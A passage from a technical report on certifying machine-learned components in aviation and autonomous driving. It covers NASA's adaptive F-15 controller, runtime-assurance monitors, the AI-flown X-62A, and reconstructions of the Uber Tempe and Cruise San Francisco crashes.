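Expected approval dates have also slipped repeatedly. An old Daedalean roadmap showed level C certification for both traffic detection and landing guidance in 2023. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported a later target of early 2025 for traffic detection. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that the agency's framework made a Level 1 certification possible in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). A background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* then gave early 2026 as a possible date for a traffic detection system.

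EASA does not appear to have announced any such approval by late 2026. Its September paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities lists guidance, research and proposed rules among its recent work, but no certified product. The clearest result in the US or Europe is still the FAA's issue paper for the cruise adviser, which is an agreement about evidence. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on work from 2021 to 2024, also found uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

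More ambitious uses may be a long way off. Mitchell told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and approvals for Level 3B only in 2050. These dates are second-hand, and EASA might well move sooner, since it has already proposed rules for Level 2.

Learned components cannot yet be certified at levels A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's statement that it will initially accept only applications with no learned components at those levels. EASA told Halldale that its 2025 proposal also limits criticality at first, but did not specify the levels. The draft joint standard covers nothing above level C, and its committee has not agreed on guidance for higher levels. The FAA wants to start with functions like the cruise adviser and expand as confidence grows, so it has no certification route ready for levels A and B either.

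The committee says it set the limit to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The amount of testing required suggests a similar limit. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a component meets the failure rate associated with level D takes about 3,000 representative hours without a failure. Level C takes about 300,000 hours, which a large fleet or a very good simulator might supply. Level B would take 30 million, and developers of a learned component cannot rely instead on traces and readable code, as conventional developers do.

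In its old roadmap, Daedalean planned to upgrade its runway camera system to level B in 2024, which would have let the system control the aircraft directly in an emergency landing. Under the present limits, a network could at most help the pilot find the runway.

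## Learned flight control inside fixed limits

The FAA and EASA do not yet have a way to certify a learned component whose failure could destroy an aircraft, but test pilots have flown with such components since at least 2006. A NASA F-15 carried neural networks that helped move its control surfaces and kept adjusting during flight. More recently, machine-learned agents have flown a modified F-16 in mock dogfights. Engineers allowed these flights without fully understanding what the learned components might do, because they had ways to take control away from them.

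### A network that adjusted to a stuck tail

NASA built the Intelligent Flight Control System to help pilots keep control of a damaged aircraft. The pilot's stick movements go into a reference model, a short calculation of how an undamaged F-15 should respond. Conventional control laws then calculate how far to move each control surface to get that response. If the aircraft responds differently, three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, add corrections to the commands. Each network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, and the three have 23 weights in total.

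Eighty times a second, the software changes each weight slightly:

```
change in weight = −G × (error × input + L × |error| × weight) × 0.0125
```

G sets the speed of learning, and the term with L pulls large weights back towards zero. The engineers also capped the weights and made the networks ignore errors inside a "dead zone". They set this zone at 120 per cent of the errors they saw when an undamaged aircraft manoeuvred fairly hard. Unlike the collision-avoidance and runway networks, this was a learning system.

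To simulate damage, the engineers used software to lock the left stabilator in place. An F-15 has two stabilators, the moving halves of its tailplane, which provide most of its pitch and roll control. With one stuck, pulling back on the stick made the aircraft roll faster than it pitched. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports how two pilots rated the aircraft's handling while flying in formation with another aircraft. They used a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), on which any rating below 4 is good.

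| Left stabilator | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Stuck at its normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Stuck 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Stuck 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in both |

Pilot A's first rating improved from 5 to 3 with the network still off. The pilots were learning to fly the damaged aircraft, partly by moving the stick diagonally without realising it, which left the network little to improve. With the network on, pitch control generally got better, and after one of the failures Pilot A thought the aircraft felt almost undamaged. Pilot B, however, experienced a roll oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response fall out of step and sustain each other.

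The engineers could trace the oscillation because the networks were so small. One weight, which fed roll signals into the pitch control, had grown large. Another weight could have compensated but had stopped at −0.15. When the engineers changed it to −0.5 in a model of the aircraft, the normal roll response returned. The weight had never moved that far in flight because the roll errors were inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation. A smaller dead zone would let the network respond but could also make it too sensitive. Interpretability helped the engineers here, though nobody could have done the same by hand with a million weights.

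Two pilots and one task provide only weak evidence, and the pilots' own learning makes the comparison harder to interpret. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes concluded that the system's behaviour "was not always consistent".

### Measuring a controller that keeps changing

In a second set of tests, the engineers made the aircraft less stable. The F-15's canards, small extra wings ahead of the main ones, normally moved with the angle of the oncoming air to keep the aircraft neutrally stable. The engineers reversed that movement in steps. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the resulting phase margins, which measure how much extra lag a control loop can absorb before it becomes unstable.

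| Canard setting (normal is 1) | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.0 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.5 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

These results are much better than the pilot ratings. At the worst setting, the network restored nearly all the margin that the simulated failure had removed.

The weights did not clearly settle. They kept changing when the pilot repeated a demanding manoeuvre at the −1.5 setting, and one reached its cap. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely but had less margin at high frequencies, and further learning in that direction could eventually have made the control system shake the airframe. The learning rule could not prevent this directly because it responded to errors and had no measurement of stability margin.

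Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* outlines how engineers justify a conventional controller. They show that the control algorithm tolerates inaccuracies in their model of the aircraft, using margins like these, and that the software implements the algorithm exactly. Flight tests then check both. The F-15's networks changed the algorithm during flight, so the one flying a minute later differed slightly from the one whose margins had been calculated. To calculate the margins, Bosworth had to fix each network weight at its average over a manoeuvre, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary.

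The designers had a mathematical proof that the weights and errors would stay within bounds. The proof was useful, but it did not show that the weights would stop changing, and they could still change a lot within those bounds.

*Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) explains why controllers that learn in flight are hard to certify. Fast learning often causes oscillation. A controller that works well produces little error to learn from, so engineers may have to add deliberate disturbances, which make the aircraft fly worse. Complete requirements are also hard to write because nobody can list every way an aircraft might be damaged. Where engineers can list the conditions, they already have a simpler method called gain scheduling. They store a separate group of settings for each combination of speed, height and configuration, and test each group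 as an ordinary fixed controller.

### Stopping a runaway command

The F-15's main flight computers had four redundant channels, but the networks ran on a single processor with no backup. The engineers mainly feared a "hardover", in which a faulty command quickly drives a control surface to one extreme and keeps it there. They therefore put safety monitors in the main computers that could disconnect the networks and return to the conventional control laws. The pilot required that no disconnection jolt the aircraft by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

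In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues describe how the first monitor failed in simulation. It was designed to disconnect the networks when the aircraft left a set range of angles, rates and accelerations. When the engineers inserted a pitch-up hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g as intended, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. A hardover in roll never tripped the monitor.

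They kept this monitor and added another, a "floating limiter", which puts a moving window around each network command. The command can change at full speed inside the window, while the window follows it slowly. A command that keeps going in one direction soon reaches the edge. The software then slows the command, stops the learning and starts a timer. It disconnects the network after a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw. In the same pitch-up test, the peak fell to about 2.3 g.

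The engineers checked this by simulating a hardover at every half-second of each manoeuvre. In one case, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 per cent of its design limit without the limiter and stayed below 80 per cent with it. But the limiter was sometimes too quick, and with the most severe simulated failures it could disconnect the network almost as soon as the network came on. A large correction for serious damage can resemble a runaway command, so a monitor of this kind may disconnect the network when the pilot most needs it. In the actual flights, according to a summary by Bosworth, the only safety disconnections followed very aggressive inputs from the pilot.

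### Guarding a floor

The F-15's protections are an early version of an arrangement that engineers now call runtime assurance. It has four parts:

- An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, normally flies the aircraft.
- A runtime monitor checks whether the aircraft can still get back to safety.
- A switching rule determines when the fallback takes over and when the untrusted controller may resume.
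- A verified fallback, simple enough for conventional certification methods, brings the aircraft to a safe state.

Suppose an aircraft must stay above a fixed height, the floor. It is descending at 100 m/s, and the fallback can reduce that by 40 m/s every second. The height it needs to stop descending is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

```
100² / (2 × 40) = 125 m
```

If the system takes half a second to detect the danger and switch, the aircraft falls another 50 metres in that time. The monitor must therefore act while the aircraft is still at least 175 metres above the floor.

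| Rate of descent | Fall during the delay | Height needed to stop | Monitor must act by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 25 m | 31 m | 56 m |
| 100 m/s | 50 m | 125 m | 175 m |
| 150 m/s | 75 m | 281 m | 356 m |
| 200 m/s | 100 m | 500 m | 600 m |

The monitor has to repeat this calculation continuously, because a fixed trigger height would be higher than necessary in a gentle descent and too low in a steep one.

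These figures assume the rate of descent stays constant during the delay, but the learned controller is still flying the aircraft for that half-second and might be pushing the nose down. If it increases the descent by 20 m/s every second, the aircraft falls 52.5 metres during the delay and is then descending at 110 m/s. It needs another 151 metres to stop descending, or about 204 in all. A monitor that acted at 175 metres would let the aircraft sink 29 metres below the floor. The F-15's first monitor had a similar weakness, since it checked the acceleration the aircraft had already reached and did not allow for what would follow.

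Once engineers allow for the worst downward push the aircraft can physically make, they can prove that it stays above the floor without looking inside the network. The proof depends on the monitor, the fallback, the sensors and the physics of the aircraft, so it still holds if somebody retrains or replaces the network.

The rule for returning control to the learned controller also needs care. If the switch happens as soon as the descent stops, the controller may dive again at once, and the aircraft could spend the rest of the flight repeatedly diving and recovering above the floor. That would meet the monitor's definition of safety, but the flight would be of little use.

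### The case for trusting the learned part as little as possible

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby make the general argument in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). In the traditional view, engineers must thoroughly understand how a critical component behaves, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They propose making the learned component less critical by surrounding it with simpler systems, including conventionally engineered and highly assured ones, that guard against its mistakes. They contrast this with attempts to make the learned component itself trustworthy.

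Some invented numbers show the attraction. Suppose a learned controller needs rescuing once in 100 flight hours, and the monitor and fallback together fail in one rescue out of 10,000. The aircraft then breaks its limit about once in a million hours. Testing the whole system to that rate, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 3 million hours without a failure. Testing the two parts separately would take about 300 hours of flying and 30,000 simulated rescues. (A conventional monitor also has readable code and traceable requirements, so its case would not have to depend on the simulations alone.)

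The multiplication is valid only if the 30,000 simulated rescues resemble the situations in which the learned controller actually needs rescuing. If thick cloud causes the learned controller to make errors and also degrades the monitor's sensors, the chance of a failed rescue in cloud could be far higher than one in 10,000.

The approach is the most convincing answer so far to the problem of certifying learned control, at least where engineers can express the danger as a number such as height, speed or load. Certifiers have to understand a small program, which they know how to do, instead of a large network. The Defense Science Board's idea of checking a robot's commands in an onboard simulation was a step towards this approach.

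### Machine-learned agents in an F-16

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft and test new software. It became the test aircraft for Air Combat Evolution, a programme DARPA started in 2019 to develop trusted autonomy for air combat. The programme's agents first fought in simulators, where the best of them defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in August 2020, according to DARPA (2023).

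The agents first flew the real aircraft in December 2022, when DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) carried out 12 flight tests in 16 days against simulated opponents. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The deputy commandant of the Test Pilot School, quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), said the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to offensive ones, then to nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

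Edwards Air Force Base, which hosted the flights, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software in less than a year, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. That pace would be extraordinary under airliner rules, which require engineers to trace and retest what they change. A separate monitor makes rapid changes to the learned agents easier to defend, but if any of the changed lines were in the monitor or the fallback, engineers also needed to renew the evidence for those parts.

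A safety pilot was aboard on every flight to take over in an emergency. This is valuable protection against an agent that gradually goes wrong, but it could not have been enough in the closest passes. If the two aircraft were approaching each other at 1,200 miles per hour, 2,000 feet gave the pilot just over a second to notice a problem, decide and act. At that range, agreed separation distances and automatic limits have to provide most of the protection.

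The flights continued in 2024, and on 2 May the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the front seat. In *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, Copp (2024) reported that the aircraft exceeded 550 miles per hour as it pursued a crewed jet. Kendall's ride was a striking show of confidence, but one more flight added little evidence about safety.

Until recently, the agents mostly worked from simulated sensor data. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that real data are noisy and incomplete, so engineers left them out while testing other things. In the HAVE HEAT tests of April 2026, an agent used a real infrared sensor to track a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. The company built both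 the agent and the sensor pod, and its announcement does not give the number of failed attempts.

According to a Test Pilot School statement in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026), a parallel series, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another company's agent on the aircraft and tested improved safety rules to keep agents within operational limits set by users. The school and its contractors finished ground testing for both series within three months. The next upgrade will add a radar, more computing power and modern data links. The Air Force has published far less about how the X-62A's limits work than NASA did about the F-15's, so outsiders can't judge them in the same detail.

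### What the monitor has to see

A monitor that keeps an aircraft above a floor needs only height and rate of descent, which ordinary instruments can measure, but measurement errors matter. If the aircraft is descending at 100 m/s but the instrument reads 90, the monitor will not intervene until 146 metres, and the aircraft will sink 29 metres below the floor.

Guarding against other aircraft is harder. In a test, the other aircraft can report its position by radio, but an enemy aircraft will not. The monitor may then depend on a camera or infrared sensor and a neural network to interpret the data, and a neural network is the kind of component the monitor was supposed to guard against. *Science of Safe AI* also notes that runtime monitors lack ground truth, meaning that nothing on board can confirm what is really outside. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many monitors will need learned perception.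 They suggest reducing the trust placed in it by using several dissimilar systems and by dividing the operational design domain into much smaller pieces.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested another approach on a simulated car that follows the vehicle ahead. They estimated in advance how far the camera software's output might be from the truth, and made the car respond to the most dangerous possibility in that range. If the software puts the vehicle ahead at 40 metres but the true distance could be as little as 25, the controller acts as though it were 25. In 45 scenarios where the uncorrected system had been unsafe, the correction kept the car safe in 33, and those journeys took only 2.8 per cent longer on average.

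That improvement requires few resources, but the other 12 scenarios stayed unsafe. Miao and colleagues attribute such failures to the true state falling outside the estimated range. They used a neural network to estimate that range, so their method reduces the dependence on learned perception but does not remove it.

### Fallbacks, lost skill and surprised wingmen

A monitor only helps if it can switch to a safe fallback. In the F-15 tests, the fallback was the conventional control system, which worked because the stabilator was not actually broken. In an aircraft with real damage, switching would return the pilot to the same control laws that the network was meant to help. Damage could also make the monitor's calculations wrong. If it halves the deceleration in the earlier example to 20 m/s every second, the aircraft needs 300 metres instead of 175. Engineers can design the monitor to assume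 the worst damage, but then it will interrupt a healthy aircraft far too often.

Even without damage, a cautious monitor restricts what the learned controller can do. A learned controller that avoids the switching delay could descend at 100 m/s to 125 metres above the floor before levelling off. A monitor that allows for a final push downwards and a 20-metre error in height would take over at about 224 metres, so the controller could never use the last 99 metres, however skilful it is. In a dogfight, where height and speed matter a great deal, an opponent could learn to exploit this limit.

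Some researchers are trying to recover this lost performance by letting the guard learn. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) use a control barrier function, a formula that defines safe states and changes each command only as much as needed to keep the aircraft within them. Their version learns how wind affects the aircraft and estimates the possible error in what it has learned. It keeps a wide safety margin at first and narrows it as data arrive. They flew it on a 38-gram drone avoiding obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second.

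The result is promising for small drones, but the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and only if the aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly enough. A sudden failure, such as a stabilator jamming, might break that assumption. The approach also puts trust back in a learned component, which Bloomfield and Rushby wanted to avoid.

Limits are even less help to another pilot flying alongside, who needs to predict what the aircraft will do. An AI-controlled fighter that must stay above a minimum altitude, below 5 g and at least 100 metres from other aircraft can still climb, slow down or turn sharply left. A human wingman 150 metres to its right may be safe from a collision but cannot tell from the limits which of these to expect. If the wingman is following the aircraft in a dive, the monitor can also surprise them by suddenly pulling it out.

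Tighter limits would make the aircraft easier to predict but even less skilled. Displaying its next intended manoeuvre might help more, if the wingman has time to read it. The Test Pilot School has used simulators to study how much pilots trust an agent to handle a dogfight while they manage the wider battle, and it planned further flights to study this, according to Defence Connect. Trust isn't the same as predictability, which could be tested more directly by stopping the simulator at random moments and asking pilots what the agent will do next.

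### Permission to test and permission to serve

Larson and colleagues describe the F-15 as "certified for flight test", a much narrower finding than certification for service. NASA had to accept the risk only for one aircraft, a few trained pilots and a short list of manoeuvres. The networks could operate only between 15,000 and 35,000 feet, so an aircraft descending at 100 m/s from the lower limit still had about 45 seconds before it reached sea level. Engineers on the ground watched the networks' weights change. The team excluded any condition in which a simulated hardover overloaded the airframe, unless further analysis cleared it.

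A civil regulator must consider every aircraft of the type, flown by ordinary crews for decades over populated areas. Jacklin pointed out in 2008 that the military might tolerate some failures in restricted airspace that would be unacceptable in civil aviation. The FAA had not then certified any adaptive flight control system that learned in operation, and EASA's current proposal would still not allow one in a safety-related role.

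The X-62A's record needs the same caution. Even if nothing went wrong on any of the first 21 flights, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 13 per cent of such flights fail, and the software kept changing between them. Each flight also had a safety pilot who could take over. An uncrewed fighter would have none, so its designers would need evidence that the automatic protections are enough by themselves.

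## Two self-driving crashes reconstructed

The self-driving cars Uber tested on public roads relied on a person on board to take over from the software, much as the X-62A relied on its safety pilot. In March 2018 one of those cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee in the driver's seat was looking down at her phone. In October 2023 an empty car operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Both cars recorded enough data for investigators to reconstruct the events to within a fraction of a second.

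### Six seconds in Tempe

The fullest account of the Uber crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, a modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself at about 44 mph along a road with streetlights. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

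The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's software combined their data and gave each object one of four labels: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle's goal, for instance, was usually to continue along its lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

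The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the driving software's most harmful rule. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and predicted its path as though it had just appeared.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | None yet | None | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar makes the first detection |
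| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Lidar detects an object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary | No change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No change |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | No change |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round the object |
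| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Steering round is no longer possible; software holds back braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Alarm sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Operator turns the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

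The woman kept moving towards the car's lane throughout. She entered the left lane, which is 13.6 feet wide, about 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the car's lane 2.4 seconds later, so she was moving sideways at nearly 6 feet per second. A program that kept her earlier positions could have projected her path into the car's, whatever label it gave her. Uber's software kept losing those positions. When a label lasted long enough to show movement, the software used the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles and predicted that she would travel along the road instead of across it.

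The right label would have helped, but perhaps not immediately. The software did not assign a goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk either, and it could predict a crossing only from speeds it measured while the label "pedestrian" stayed the same.

### Why the car held back its brakes

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but received no alert when it began.

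If the hazard remained after one second, the software would brake within those limits, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently. It would not brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. That was a reasonable worry for an experimental car in traffic. Other drivers had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in 18 months, although the NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused these collisions.

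Removing the one-second wait alone would have changed little. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and the software identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking immediately within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35. After the crash, Uber removed the wait and raised the build-up limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. Together, those changes would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

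The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The Volvo system braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software had identified an emergency. The car missed her in 17 of the simulations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

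Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace. But a British laboratory, Thatcham Research, tested a standard XC90 on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably. The factory system would have served as a runtime monitor for the experimental software. After the crash, Uber and Volvo engineers solved the interference problem by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and setting priorities for the brakes.

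### The person in the driver's seat

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records show no interaction. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

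The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start braking in time to avoid the crash. It gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Research cited in the report finds that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so her job became harder as the software improved.

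Uber had made the operator's job even harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to make notes. Uber then introduced a tablet for notes and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. They had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in under a year, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings.

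### A side collision that was not one

The San Francisco crash began with another car. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from both in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
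|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman enters the crosswalk against the signal; the Cruise car is moving at 5.5 mph |
| −7.7 | Its software predicts that she will cross its lane; the car keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane; the car has reached 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic stops her in the next lane, in front of a Nissan |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses track of her, and detects her only intermittently after that |
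| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph; the software registers a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off with her underneath |
| 8.8 | The car stops again after dragging her about 20 feet |

The software used a learned component to predict that the woman would be out of the car's lane by the time it arrived, and the prediction was correct. Koopman objects that the car more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also compared the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan with the car's own path, but not with each other. Their paths indicated a possible collision between them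 almost two seconds before it happened.

Exponent argued that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. A driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision would have needed two to three seconds to respond at night and just over one second to brake, but had only 2.9 seconds. The comparison holds for a human driver, not for a computer, which does not need two seconds to respond. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if it had started braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact. This is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the crash might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision.

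Exponent traced the second movement through three steps. The software misjudged the woman's position at impact, so it registered a side collision when the car had in fact run her over. A written rule required the car to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and drove on to find another.

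The body of the woman under the car resisted its motion and made the rear left wheel turn differently from the others. The car stopped because its software treated this mismatch as a vehicle fault, not because it had identified a person. Without the fault, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never labelled or tracked them.

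Cruise's fallback was to pull over, which is usually a good choice because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. Engineers call the result a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop, not necessarily the lowest risk. He suspects that public criticism of Cruise cars blocking San Francisco's streets may have encouraged the company to get them moving again quickly. After a collision with something the software cannot identify, the safer fallback is to stay still until a person has checked.

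### Regulators and the missing part of the story

Contractors at the scene in San Francisco noticed blood and skin on the road some distance behind the car, and remote staff in Arizona had seen the car pulling over. Cruise's managers apparently did not learn this that night. They concentrated on news reports that did not mention the Nissan, and the communications team drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. An engineer reported the dragging on an internal channel at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash.

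By that morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise nevertheless briefed the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the federal road safety agency NHTSA without mentioning it. According to the investigation Cruise published, staff tried to play a 45-second video without explaining what it showed, but poor internet connections probably kept the regulators from seeing it clearly. The company's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. City officials, however, saw the full video and discussed it with Cruise that day.

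The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that one of the stated reasons was its failure to disclose the second movement. It recalled 950 cars on 2 November, and in December the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, ordered it to explain why it should not face penalties. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company cut its workforce by 24 per cent. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that by January 2024 the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating.

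Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof that anyone had intended to mislead them. Cruise and General Motors paid for the investigation, and the firm did not interview the regulators, so its finding on intent deserves some caution. Luu argues in *Cruise report*, a condensed version of the firm's report with commentary, that the behaviour Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in technology companies and probably more open than at most large ones. If so, Cruise applied the technology industry's habits in an industry where regulators expect to hear the worst news first.

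Arizona required little of Uber before the Tempe crash. A company testing with a person in the car did not have to apply for permission or explain how it would manage the risks. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash killed a woman. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. It also recommended that NHTSA make companies' voluntary safety reports compulsory and evaluate them.

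### Sorting the causes

| | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and prediction | Label kept changing and was never "pedestrian" | Lost track of the woman and had her position wrong at impact |
| Written rules and map | Discarded earlier positions; held back hard braking | Pulled over after a side collision; mislabelled lane edge |
| Missing requirements | Expect people to cross away from crosswalks; brake to soften a crash | Watch for collisions between other road users; stay still after hitting an unidentified object |
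| Human supervision | One distracted operator | Remote staff connected after the car had moved off |
| Company management | No safety division; few checks on operators | Crisis plan abandoned; dragging not pointed out to regulators |

The boundary between the first two rows is uncertain. Investigators describe what Uber's classifier produced but not how it worked internally, and Exponent's account of Cruise's tracking is heavily redacted. Both systems used machine learning, but object-tracking software often mixes learned components with hand-written code.

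The most surprising entry is Uber's failure to require its software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, because the company knew about the hazard. It trained its operators to expect them, using motorised dummies that stepped out where there was no crosswalk, and operators said they met such pedestrians routinely.

In the San Francisco crash, Exponent concluded that the changing label did not contribute to the second movement, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The wrong position led the software to wrongly register a side collision. A perfect classifier might therefore not have kept the car still, but a rule against moving would have, even with the position wrong.

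### Explaining a crash and predicting one

Investigators could explain both crashes because they knew what had happened and could trace one sequence of records back from it. At Tempe, the software predicted each path from the label and the written rules, so anyone with the list of labels can work out roughly what it would do next.

No one could have predicted the crash without having that list before the woman stepped into the road. Engineers could have known from the rules that if an object's label kept changing, the car would fail to recognise that it was crossing, but not that this woman, with this bicycle, in this light, would be one of those objects.

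Uber ran its newer software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that the software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the fault it knew about, but much weaker evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because the engineers already knew which case it had to pass.

Explaining each label would not have helped the Tempe operator, because she was not looking, and a display of changing labels would have given an attentive operator another reason to look away from the road. Predictability would have been more valuable. The NTSB calculated that she had to brake about 2 seconds before impact to stop in time. The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and sounded the alarm at 0.2 seconds. Even an attentive operator who waited to see whether the car would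 react would have braked too late. Uber could have told its operators in one sentence that the car might not brake for someone crossing away from a crosswalk.

Cruise's remote staff had live video and sound within about five seconds, which was more than enough to understand what was happening, but the car was already moving by then. It had paused for a twentieth of a second, too short for any explanation, however clear, to reach a person. If the car had been required to wait for approval, the staff could have acted on what they understood.

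Bystanders had information the software lacked, but no quick way to act on it. They could see a woman under the stopped car and had every reason to expect the car to stay there. One of them called the emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise did. Rescuers arrived about eight minutes after the crash and used the car's link to the remote staff to ask them to keep it still.

A better understanding of the models' internals would have helped the designers most. A reviewer who knew why Uber's classifier confused a woman pushing a bicycle with a vehicle might have found better training data. But the rule that discarded her earlier positions when her label changed was ordinary code that people could already read, and it was dangerous whatever caused the change.

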